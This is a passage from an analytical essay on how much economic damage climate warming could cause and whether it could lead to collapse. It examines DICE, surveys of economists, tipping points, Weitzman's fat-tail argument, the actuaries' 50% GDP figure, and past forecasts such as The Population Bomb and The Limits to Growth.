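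Carbon Tracker had also taken a side before the survey. It describes its aim as "aligning capital markets with climate reality", and its *Key Resources* presents the new report as building on its 2023 publication *Loading the DICE Against Pensions*. It took that earlier work to the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and separately criticised the damage estimates that central banks use. This history is a reason to want the full list of questions and the number of refusals, though it doesn't make the scientists wrong, and Exeter's researchers led the project. The Institute for Policy Integrity deserves the same scrutiny because it also argues for cutting emissions.

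In remarks published by Common Dreams, Abrams said that economic models might show a 10% loss of GDP at 3–4°C of warming, while scientists say the economy will "cease to function as we know it". The two statements are hard to compare because an economy that stops functioning as we know it could become much poorer or still grow.

Economists also disagree among themselves. They produced both the 2% and the 53% estimates for 3°C of warming, and the range around the higher one (29–77%) overlaps most of the Exeter range. Trusting only economists would therefore not settle which estimate to use.

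### Finding omissions and forecasting totals

Climate scientists can be trusted when they point out impacts that economic models omit, because this doesn't require training in economics. An ecologist can see, for example, that a model leaves out forest dieback. Many economists agree that the models have such gaps. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* acknowledges that models built up sector by sector cover many kinds of damage only partly or not at all.

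Readers can't tell from a list of omissions how much higher the damage estimate should be. DICE's estimate already includes 1.5 percentage points at 3°C for tipping points and missing harms, so a critic who finds a missing harm still has to show that this allowance is too small.

Economists' best reply is that people respond to losses by changing what they grow, buy and trade, which reduces the damage. Having more time also helps limit losses. The median estimate from Howard and Sylvan's respondents was a loss of 6% if the world reached 3°C in 2050, but 4% if it took until 2100.

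How much these responses help depends on how easily people can replace what they lose. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is high when one good easily takes the place of another and zero when it can't do so at all. Suppose that food makes up 4% of world output, roughly farming's present share, and that harvests everywhere fall by half. A standard formula for combining food with everything else gives

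output = (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Output here is a share of its former level. The result varies greatly with *σ*:

| How easily other goods replace food | Loss of total output |
|---|---|
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 2% |
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.2) | 11% |
| With great difficulty (*σ* = 0.1) | 29% |
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 50% |

Other goods and services can't replace food, so economists' reassurance is most convincing when losses are local enough for trade to cover, and scientists' warnings are most convincing when many regions lose their harvests at once. Crop and climate scientists are best qualified to judge whether warming could halve the world's harvests, while economists are best qualified to estimate *σ*, which measures how easily other goods can substitute for food, though they have never measured it after a loss that large.

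Keen complains in Carbon Tracker's press release that economists' papers on warming were published only because other economists refereed them, and that climate scientists would have rejected them. Joint review by climate scientists and economists would be a sensible remedy and fits Ballantyne's advice. Economists should then also referee a claim that 3°C of warming would destroy 44–88% of output.

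### Economists agree on action more than on damage

The Institute for Policy Integrity's 2015 survey suggests that economists are not more conservative than scientists on climate policy, though it noted that policymakers and journalists often portray them that way. In the 2021 survey, 74% of respondents said that "immediate and drastic action is necessary", and less than 1% said that climate change was not a serious problem. Two-thirds thought that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would probably outweigh the costs, while 12% disagreed. Most respondents (76%) also thought that warming would probably harm long-run growth, but they agreed much less about the size of the damage. At 3°C of warming, the standard deviation of their estimates was larger than the median, even after Howard and Sylvan had removed the extremes.

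Respondents' support for action doesn't follow directly from their median damage estimates. They put the cost of holding warming to 2°C at 4% of GDP in 2075. Interpolating between the median damage estimates for 1.2°C and 3°C gives a loss of about 2.8% of GDP at 2°C, so holding warming to 2°C rather than 3°C would avoid damage of only about 2.2% of GDP that year. Howard and Sylvan caution that the costs and damages come from different scenarios and can't be compared directly, and the cost figures are at the high end of the literature. Still, most respondents must have considered more than the median estimate for 2075. They may have been thinking of larger losses after that date or the chance of a much worse outcome. They may also have cared about who bears the damage, since 89% expected warming to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

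An economist who expects a 3% loss and one who expects 40% can support the same policy. An earlier survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity found that most economists surveyed favoured American emissions cuts whatever other countries did, but their estimates of the social cost of carbon varied widely. In NYU Law's *Institute for Policy Integrity survey shows top economists agree on climate change*, Richard Revesz, the institute's faculty director, concluded that economists "agree about the severe effects of climate change on our economy". The wide range of estimates, however, shows that they had not agreed on how severe those effects would be.

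## What would it take for climate damage to become collapse?

Published estimates of the damage from about 3°C of warming range from 2% to 88% of world output. Almost all of them are losses relative to what output would have been without climate damage, so people could still be richer than they are today even after a large loss. If income per person would otherwise grow by 1.7% a year, slightly below the central projection of Müller and colleagues, the loss would have to exceed about 71% (1 − 1/1.017^74) to leave people poorer in 2100 than they are today.

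| Growth without climate damage | Income in 2100 with no loss | Income in 2100 with a 50% loss | Loss that brings income down to today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | 3.5 times today's | 1.7 times | 71% |
| 1% a year | 2.1 times | 1.0 times | 52% |
| 0.5% a year | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 31% |

Only the most extreme published estimates exceed the threshold if growth is 1.7%, but Bilal and Känzig's central estimate of 53% is well above it if growth is 0.5%.

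### What the end points hide

Some countries can get poorer even while average world income rises. Burke and colleagues projected that average income in the poorest 40% of countries would be 75% lower in 2100 than it would be without climate change. If income there would otherwise grow by 1.7% a year, people in those countries would be about 13% poorer in 2100 than they are today.

The end points also don't show how quickly the loss arrives. A 50% loss that builds up evenly over 74 years slows growth from 1.7% to about 0.75% a year, and each generation is still richer than the last. If the whole loss instead arrived between 2070 and 2080, income would rise to 2.1 times today's level by 2070, then fall by 41% to 1.24 times today's level by 2080. In the Great Depression, American output fell by about a quarter and recovered within a decade. People in 2080 would still be richer than people are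 now, but if their economy did not recover, most of them would reasonably call that a collapse.

The arithmetic also assumes that the damage does not affect baseline growth. An economy that spends heavily on repairs has less money for research, schools and new machines, so a large loss could lower that growth rate.

Income is only part of what people mean by collapse. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. The decline must affect most people and be hard to reverse. The paper distinguishes global collapse from a "broken world", in which many societies fail but some large industrial ones survive, and from local collapses of vulnerable states. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition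 that adds political fragmentation or state failure. By these definitions, a country could lose half its income without collapsing if it could still feed and protect its people, but a much smaller loss could lead to collapse if the government lost control. A forecast of collapse therefore needs evidence about how lost output destroys a society's ability to function.

### Why DICE cannot show a society breaking down

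DICE has no step of this kind. It calculates output as

output = (1 − *Λ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × *A* × *L*^(1 − *γ*) × *K*^*γ*

where *Ω* is the share lost to climate damage, *Λ* the share spent on cutting emissions, *A* productivity, *L* population and *K* capital, such as machines and buildings. The constant *γ* sets how strongly output depends on capital. The modeller fixes the future paths of *A* and *L* in advance, and no amount of damage changes them.

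In *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, Steve Keen, Tim Lenton and four colleagues raised the damage coefficient in a 2017 version of DICE from 0.00236 to 0.18236, so that 2.3°C of warming destroyed about 98% of output. The simulated economy stagnated and then returned to growth. With a coefficient of 0.16236, it caught up with Nordhaus's original projection by 2500. When damage passed 99%, the software could not find a solution, which is a failure of the calculation rather than a simulated collapse.

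The recovery follows from the equation. In the run with 98% damage, consumption fell below $400 per person a year, possibly too little to live on, but population and productivity still followed their preset paths, and everyone kept a job because the model assumes full employment. Losing capital also does limited harm. If *γ* is 0.3, a common value, an economy that loses 90% of its capital still produces half as much as before (0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.5). At the worst point, the simulated economy's capital was worth a twentieth of a year's output. American capital was worth 3.36 years' output in 2019 and has never been worth less than one year's output.

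These runs also used the climate policy that the model calculated to be best, which was to stop industrial emissions immediately and remove carbon dioxide from the air starting in 2160. When Keen and colleagues ruled out the removal, the economy still recovered, but later. They expect the same in versions of DICE by the economists Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, in which warming also harms capital and productivity.

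Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE can't generate an economic collapse. This is slightly too strong, since a 98% loss that lasts for generations is a collapse of output. But DICE can't generate the aftermath, such as famine, war, mass default or a permanent failure to recover. Because the model leaves these out, its resilience isn't evidence that a real economy would be resilient. The test isn't evidence that collapse is more likely either, because the researchers chose the 98% loss to see how the model would respond.

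### What tipping points add

People who think ordinary damage estimates are too low often point to tipping points. Nordhaus first estimated that a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation would cost 25% of world GDP, then raised this to 30%. According to Keen and colleagues, he gave a shutdown a probability of only 0.6% with 3°C of warming in 2090, and 3.4% with 6°C in 2175. Multiplying 0.6% by 30% gives an average loss of about 0.2% of GDP, but by his estimate the actual loss from a shutdown would be 30% if it happened and zero if it didn't.

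Nordhaus allowed for this by assuming that people strongly dislike large risks. He estimated that they would pay 1% of world GDP to avoid the 3°C risk, about six times the average loss, and 7% to avoid the 6°C risk. This danger made up about half of his total damage estimate at 3°C, so the total depended heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Another model, FUND, showed a modest overall benefit from a slowdown of the circulation.

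Most economic studies of tipping points report their effect on the social cost of carbon, not on GDP. Kemp and colleagues cite results ranging from a 10% chance that this cost doubles to an eightfold rise in the optimal carbon price. An eightfold rise means that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth eight times as much, not that the economy shrinks by eight times as much. If income grew 1.7% a year, even Nordhaus's 30% loss would leave it at 2.4 times today's level in 2100. To cause a collapse, a tipping point would have to do far more damage than that, set off other tipping points, or strike too quickly for people to adjust.

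### Weitzman's fat tails

From 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes might matter more for policy than all the likely ones. His argument relied partly on fat-tailed distributions, in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Climate sensitivity might have a fat tail because calculating it means dividing by *λ*, the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming. Lowering *λ* therefore raises the calculated sensitivity by more than an equal increase in *λ* reduces it.

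The probability of very high climate sensitivity remains uncertain. Kemp and colleagues attribute to the IPCC an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range, which suggests roughly a 17% chance of exceeding 4°C. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the IPCC's narrower range made catastrophic warming look less likely, but that thawing permafrost and tipping points could still bring surprises.

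The other part of Weitzman's argument concerns how much a loss hurts. Losing $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so economists usually count harm as rising faster than the money lost. In one standard formula,

harm = 1/(share of income left) − 1

| Income lost | Harm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, reports that Weitzman thought 12°C of warming might destroy 99% of output, while Nordhaus's damage formula gave about 30%. The first loss is about three times as large as the second, but it does about 230 times as much harm if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of income. On that assumption, if the chance of 12°C is one in a thousand, people should be willing to give up about 9% of their income to remove the risk if Weitzman is right and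 about 0.04% if Nordhaus is right.

Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough and the harm has no upper limit, the average harm is infinite, so people should give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. Nordhaus replied that this result needs special conditions: very fat tails, a formula in which harm grows without limit as income approaches zero, and a society that can't learn about the danger in time to change course. The same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending against asteroids.

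Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the formula and that any upper limit on harm removes it, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) lists this limit among the assumptions that can greatly change damage estimates, along with the thickness of the tail, the damage function, aversion to risk and discounting. Learning helps only if the warning comes early enough, and an ice sheet could pass its threshold long before anyone is sure of the danger.

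Neither figure for 12°C has much evidence behind it. The Cato Institute article says that Weitzman gave no evidence for losses so far above the usual extrapolations, and that careful estimates generally stop at 6°C, so figures for higher temperatures come from extending a curve. The current version of DICE gives 50% at 12°C (0.003467 × 12²), instead of 30%, only because Barrage and Nordhaus raised the coefficient. Warming of 12°C would take about two centuries even with very high emissions and a strong climate response. Weitzman's argument is therefore a reason to take extreme risks seriously, but it is no basis for estimating the probability of collapse this century.

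### The case for studying collapse

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more and the ways in which one crisis can set off another. They give four reasons for concern:

- Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of some earlier societies.
- Warming could directly trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Several stresses, such as food shortages and financial losses, could strike together and spread between countries, as the 2008 financial crisis did.
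- A hotter world might find it harder to recover from some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The most concrete evidence in "Climate Endgame" concerns food. In the world's top four maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. This is strong evidence that severe warming could disrupt the food trade, but a 10% loss of one crop is far from societal collapse. The paper also calculates that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of those places are in already fragile states.

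The historical comparison is weaker. Kemp and colleagues advise care in drawing lessons from premodern societies, because modern food and transport systems can make up for a local failure. But these systems can also spread disruption when many countries depend on a few suppliers.

Kemp and colleagues treat all this as a research agenda and give no probability of collapse. Steel and colleagues don't give one either, and argue only that the risk in this century is "non-negligible". They treat 4°C of warming as a rough threshold for global collapse, based on earlier warnings from scientists and the World Bank. They note that 4°C lies within the IPCC's very likely range for 2081–2100 in two high-emission scenarios. That makes 4°C possible under those scenarios, but not necessarily likely. The best estimate in the lower of the two is 3.6°C, and the very likely range for the intermediate scenario,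 SSP2-4.5, ends at 3.5°C. They argue that local collapses could happen with much less warming, because repeated flooding could spoil the fresh water of low coral islands at a little over 2°C.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied to *Climate Endgame* in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agree that catastrophes should be studied but deny that researchers have neglected them. The most extreme emissions scenarios account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts, although many experts now consider those scenarios implausible. They also reject SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat, because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. They consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible upper path, with a loss of about 2–15% of world GDP in 2100. They add that income per person more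 than doubles in most countries even in SSP3, the scenario with the slowest growth.

Burgess and colleagues are right to criticize the scenarios, but their damage range comes from a single study by Kahn's team, whose method assumes that people eventually adapt to any climate. Bilal and Känzig estimate a 53% loss at 3°C, which is well within the warming that Burgess and colleagues accept as plausible.

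Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answer that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A high-emissions scenario describes only emissions, so a study can use one without asking whether societies would survive. They also say that strong feedbacks could produce high temperatures from moderate emissions, and that a fragile society might fail at moderate temperatures. Both points are reasonable, but they add possible routes to collapse without showing that any of them is probable.

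### Where the actuaries' 50% came from

In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2025), a British professional body for experts in insurance and pension risk, warned that the world economy "could face a 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090". The press release announced a report written with scientists at the University of Exeter. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, did not calculate the 50% there. They took it from the institute's 2023 paper *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which reached it in four steps:

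1. Choose a temperature at which the economy loses 100% of GDP. The paper suggested 4, 5 or 6°C.
2. Draw an S-shaped curve of losses that rises to 100% at that temperature. Carbon Tracker provided the analysis behind the curves.
3. Assume a rate of warming. At about 0.3°C per decade, the world passes 2°C by 2050 and reaches 3°C by 2080.
4. Read off the date when the loss reaches 50%.

The paper assumes that an economy fails completely at some temperature, then calculates when losses would reach 50%. It puts that date between 2070 and 2090, "depending on how you parameterise the distribution". At 3°C, its curves give a loss of about 30% if total ruin comes at 6°C and about 80% if it comes at 4°C. The calculation doesn't include harvests, floods or bankruptcies, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't model individual risks.

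Actuaries call this a reverse stress test, in which an insurer imagines its own bankruptcy and works backwards to find what could cause it. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show that bankruptcy is coming. Trust and colleagues also recommend starting from the highest available estimate of loss and lowering it when evidence shows it is too high. That may be prudent for deciding how much money to keep in reserve, but a forecast made this way would take its number from the most extreme study, however weak that study's evidence. Their report also used loss projections that relied on the paper by Kotz and colleagues, which *Nature* retracted later that year.

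The wording became more confident as others repeated it, although no new calculation supported the change. The question in the 2023 paper was when "we expect" a 50% loss, and the 2025 press release said the economy "could face" one. On the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' page for *Planetary Solvency*, the lead author, Sandy Trust, says the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction". The University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* says the team "predicted" it.

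"Contraction" is also misleading, because a damage curve gives the loss relative to what income would have been without climate damage. If income per person would otherwise grow 1.7% a year, a 50% loss in 2070 would still leave it about 5% above today's level, and the same loss in 2090 would leave it 47% above. Growth might well stop in a world suffering such damage, but the actuaries' curve doesn't model that.

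The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has corrected a different misreading. A table in the report classed both 3°C of warming by 2050 and more than 4 billion deaths as "extreme", and some readers took this to mean that the warming would cause the deaths. The institute explains that the table only ranks severity. The report doesn't project deaths, because there was too little research on how the different risks would combine to cause them.

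### Armed conflict and migration

War is one way economic damage could destroy a society's ability to function. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues collected the judgements of 11 experts from several disciplines. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but they considered poverty and weak government much more important and were unsure how climate exerts its influence. On average, they estimated a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially raise the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance that 4°C would.

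These are opinions about a rise in risk, not measurements, and they concern wars within countries. Many countries have had civil wars since 1945 while the world economy kept growing. The findings support concern about fragile states much more than they support a forecast of global collapse. The review *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* similarly argues that heatwaves are unlikely to bring down a civilisation unless conflict, displacement or famine accompanies them.

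Climate damage might lead to conflict by causing migration. According to a Cato Institute article, if half of the world's people had to move over 150 years, about 0.33% would move each year. At least 0.36% a year moved from the countryside to cities between 1950 and 2000, while income per person doubled. This comparison shows that the total number of people could be managed. But most of those migrants stayed in their own countries, and refugees often arrive in sudden waves. The article says India and Myanmar are unlikely to welcome large numbers of Bangladeshis. It also says that damage estimates leave out the cost of conflict over migration, so a low estimate is no evidence that this cost would be small.

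### Multiplying the links

The probability of a particular route to collapse is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that all the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Step | Invented probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Emissions warm the planet about as strongly as scientists expect | 90% |
| The world emits enough to reach 3°C | 30% |
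| Severe shocks strike many important regions at once | 50% |
| World output falls by more than half against baseline | 20% |
| Institutions fail across most of the world and do not recover | 5% |

The product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.14%. The climate science consensus mainly concerns the physics in the top row. If further research raised that row's figure from 90% to 99%, the product would rise by a tenth, to about 0.15%.

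The probability that institutions fail is much less certain, and one person might say 0.5% where another says 50%:

| Chance that institutions fail | Chance of collapse if the physics is 90% certain | If the physics is 99% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 5% | 1 in 740 | 1 in 670 |
| 50% | 1 in 74 | 1 in 67 |

The hundredfold disagreement about institutions produces a hundredfold range in the estimated probability of collapse, and even perfect knowledge of the physics would barely narrow that range. Someone who accepts all of the physics can therefore still think collapse very unlikely.

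The multiplication can also make collapse look less likely than it is. Anyone can make the product tiny by splitting one step into five and giving each a modest probability. The steps also tend to happen together, since a world of hostile, poorly governed countries would probably emit more, adapt less and fight more. Multiplying their overall probabilities, without accounting for how each step changes the next, therefore gives too low an answer. The product also covers only one route to collapse. If there were ten separate routes, each with a probability of 0.14%, the total would be about 1.4%.

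Kemp and colleagues use a different calculation to argue that catastrophe is less remote than it seems. They name five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, climate impacts, the fragility of societies and human responses. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough. High emissions do no damage by themselves if the climate responds weakly, and a fragile society may survive if no severe shock reaches it. The formula is better suited to separate dangers that could each cause a catastrophe alone than to stages of a single process. The 99% is also only an illustration. Replacing it with 99.9% gives 0.5%, and replacing it with 90% gives 41%.

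### Acting on a small or unknown probability

How likely a disaster must be to justify precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much it helps. Suppose that spending 1% of income would halve the chance of a 90% loss. Counting only money, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above

0.01 / (0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The threshold falls to about 0.2% with the formula that counts a loss as more harmful to poorer people. The government only has to judge whether the chance of collapse is likely to be above the threshold. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 10%, since it should act in either case. Cutting emissions also prevents ordinary damage, which lowers the threshold further and may make the spending worthwhile even if the chance of collapse is zero.

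European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their chance of failing in any year to no more than 0.5%. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) proposes that governments likewise decide how much risk of the worst outcome they will accept. The insurance standard would be far too lax for a civilisation, however, because nobody could replace a failed world economy the way customers can replace a failed insurer, and an annual risk of 0.5% compounds to about 31% over 74 years.

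Preparing too little can also cost more than preparing too much. The Cato Institute article describes a 2018 study by the economist John Hassler and colleagues, which compared imposing a high carbon tax when warming turns out to be nearly harmless with doing nothing when it turns out to be very harmful. The unnecessary tax cost little, while the losses from doing nothing grew quickly. When nobody can agree on the probabilities, analysts can choose the policy whose worst possible mistake is least costly. Rising and colleagues list this approach, called minimax regret, among the alternatives to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

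None of this justifies every measure proposed to avoid disaster, because the remedies carry risks too. Burgess and colleagues recall that exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that talk of catastrophe could make people feel hopeless and do less. Some technical remedies might make the worst outcomes worse. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but Kemp and colleagues warn that if a war or another crisis stopped the spraying, the warming it had offset would return abruptly.

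## How have earlier forecasts of collapse fared?

Most forecasts of climate collapse are for future dates, so nobody can check them yet. But people have predicted social breakdown from environmental trends since 1798, when the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would outgrow food, and some later predictions gave dates that have now passed.

### Famine in the 1970s

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb*. Smithsonian Magazine quotes its forecast that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The world's population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. Ehrlich thought farmers could not keep up. The "stork had passed the plow", in a phrase quoted in The Conversation's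 *A long fuse*.

Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, roughly a hundredth of the toll Ehrlich had forecast, and the world death rate fell. In the 2010s famine killed 1.1 million, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). That opinion piece objects to the *New York Times* calling Ehrlich's predictions "premature" in its March 2026 obituary of him. The objection is fair, because Ehrlich had named the decade. The claim that population will eventually outgrow food is a different one, and nobody can test it without a date.

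Ehrlich was right that world population would keep growing. It reached about 4.4 billion in 1980 and has since passed 8 billion. His forecast of famine failed because farmers responded with new varieties of wheat and rice, more fertiliser and more irrigation, a change known as the green revolution. According to a biographical note on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich later admitted underestimating the green revolution, but argued that famine stayed rare partly because birth rates fell, which his book had encouraged.

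Falling birth rates can't explain much of the error. The world had about 35 births per thousand people in 1968 and about 28 a decade later. If the rate had stayed at 35, the population in 1978 would have been only about 3% larger, and the extra people would all have been small children.

### The wager with Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the difference between $1,000 and the bundle's inflation-adjusted price in 1990. All five prices fell, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets*. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the bundle had lost about 58% of its real value.

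Many people took this as proof that technology overcomes scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, checked the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets, by a wide margin. Simon was lucky that the bet started in 1980, when metal prices were high after a decade of shocks. The longer record is also limited evidence, because the 98 possible bets contain only ten full decades that don't overlap, but the single decade of the original bet clearly proved very little.

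The bet was also a poor test of Ehrlich's famine forecast, because he could have won it even if the forecast was wrong. Between 1900 and 2007, the prices of these metals often rose for a decade at a time, yet people became much richer and better fed.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second wager, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004. The list began with higher temperatures and more carbon dioxide in the air, according to the economics website Econlib. Simon refused, saying that the items measured physical conditions and not human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on both temperature and carbon dioxide, though the temperature bet was fairly safe because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled 1992 and 1993. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* describes a later scoring that also gave them the item on farmland per person, which population growth almost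 guaranteed would fall. But people can eat better from less land if yields rise, so a fall in farmland per person does not necessarily mean more hunger.

### Fifty million environmental refugees

A United Nations University press release of 11 October 2005, *Environmental refugees to top 50 million in 5 years*, cited predictions that by 2010 the world would have to cope with "as many as 50 million people" escaping environmental decline. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* traces the number to a 1995 paper by Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford. Myers started from an estimate that 25 million people were already environmental refugees and expected the total to double.

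The reasoning was that people would lose their livelihoods to spreading deserts, eroding soil and rising seas, and then leave. The number grew as others repeated it. In 2008 the president of the UN General Assembly spoke of 50 to 200 million people by 2010, according to an article quoted by Appell (2011). His lower limit was the 50 million that the 2005 press release had given as an upper limit.

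In 2011 journalists checked some of the places a UN map had marked as likely sources of refugees, and found that their populations were growing. The UN Environment Programme took the map off its website. *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees* (Bojanowski, 2011) reported that the expected migration had "failed to materialize". By then a researcher at a scientific conference had cited 50 million refugees as a UN projection for 2020.

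The check was weaker than the headlines implied. Skeptical Science points out that it rested on census figures from four tropical islands. A growing population also doesn't show that nobody left. If a region has 200,000 more births than deaths in a year, its population will grow even if 100,000 people leave that year.

The larger problem is that nobody had agreed whom to count. In *Environmental Refugees*, Myers included people who stayed in their own countries and people driven out by a mixture of drought, deforestation, population pressure and poverty. A census can't separate a farmer who left because of drought from one who left because of debt, especially if the drought caused the debt. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which counts people displaced within their own countries, estimated that sudden disasters displaced about 42 million people in 2010. That is close to 50 million,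 but many of them went home within weeks or months, whereas Myers meant people who had left more or less permanently.

The environmental pressures were real, so the forecast's weak step was its assumption about how people would respond to them. The poorest often can't afford to move. Others travel a short distance, send one family member to work in a city, or rebuild where they were. Some move to river deltas and coastal cities, which are more dangerous but have jobs. The forecast may have been wrong by a large factor, but it was too vague for anyone to measure the error.

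### The Limits to Growth

The most elaborate of these forecasts was *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople and scholars. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a "sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

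In its "standard run", which assumed no great change in how society worked, *The Limits to Growth* projected a decline in the twenty-first century. Critics have often said, wrongly, that the book predicted collapse by 2000. Meadows and colleagues warned that the exact timing of the decline was "not meaningful", and they also ran scenarios that avoided collapse.

The standard run collapses in stages:

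1. Mining and drilling use only 5% of the world's capital until about half of the resources are gone.
2. The remaining deposits are harder to reach. When 30% of the resources are left, extraction takes half of all capital.
3. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output falls.
4. Farms lose fertiliser and machinery, and health services decline.
5. The death rate rises and population falls.

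Growth makes large reserves run out surprisingly fast. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a share *r* each year, it will last about

ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years

The standard run started with resources that would last 250 years at constant use. If use grows by 4% a year, they last about 60 years, and doubling the supply adds only about 16 more. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in the model, growth still ended in collapse, this time through pollution. The 4% calculation is correct, but it assumes that use keeps growing at that rate even as the resource becomes scarce. Economists such as Robert Solow objected that scarcity would raise prices, and that people would then use less, recycle more or switch to something else.

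### Matching the curve before it turns

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, made the best-known comparisons of the model with real data. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found that data from 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run fairly closely. Food per person was within about 5% of the model in 2000, and industrial output per person was within 15%. Population matched too, but only because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model, and the two errors cancelled out.

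*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended the comparison to 2010 and highlighted what the standard run projected next. Industrial output per person would start to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates would rise from 2020, and population would fall from about 2030. The economist John Quiggin (2014), in a piece also titled *Is global collapse imminent?*, noticed that this forecast had a date and called it "a pretty big call".

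The decline did not start when forecast. The United Nations' *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* reports that manufacturing output per person, measured as inflation-adjusted value added, rose 18%, from $1,657 in 2015 to $1,956 in 2025. Death rates did rise in 2020, but the cause was a pandemic, which World3 does not include, and they later fell back.

Forty years of agreement gave so little warning of this failure because the data came from before the turning point. Imagine two cars driving at 100 kilometres an hour, one with fuel for 500 kilometres and the other with fuel for 1,000. For the first five hours they cover exactly the same distance, so a perfect record of their speed says nothing about which car will stop first. In general,

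odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if collapse is coming) / (chance of the data if it isn't)

If both possibilities imply the same growth up to 2010, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Turner's match supports World3's account of how industry, food and population grow together, but it hardly tests the steep rise in extraction costs that causes the model's collapse.

Only data on resources could distinguish the two scenarios, and Turner's were ambiguous. Estimates of the energy originally in the ground ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules. The low figure matched the standard run, while the high one matched a scenario with far better technology. Turner acknowledged that the agreement was "not a complete validation".

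*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. The third column shows how often each scenario was among the closest to the data, counting ties. The last column is calculated from Herrington's figures for the latest five years of data.

| Scenario | What happens | Times closest | Change in food per person in the model, as a multiple of the real change |
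|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 | −2.4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | −1.8 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 | −0.9 |
| Same technology, with limits on consumption | Stability | 3 | −1.8 |

A scenario of decline without collapse fitted the data best, by one point. Herrington cautions that the scenarios often barely differ before 2020 and that another year or two of data could change the ranking. Herrington concludes that the model does not establish whether a collapse will follow.

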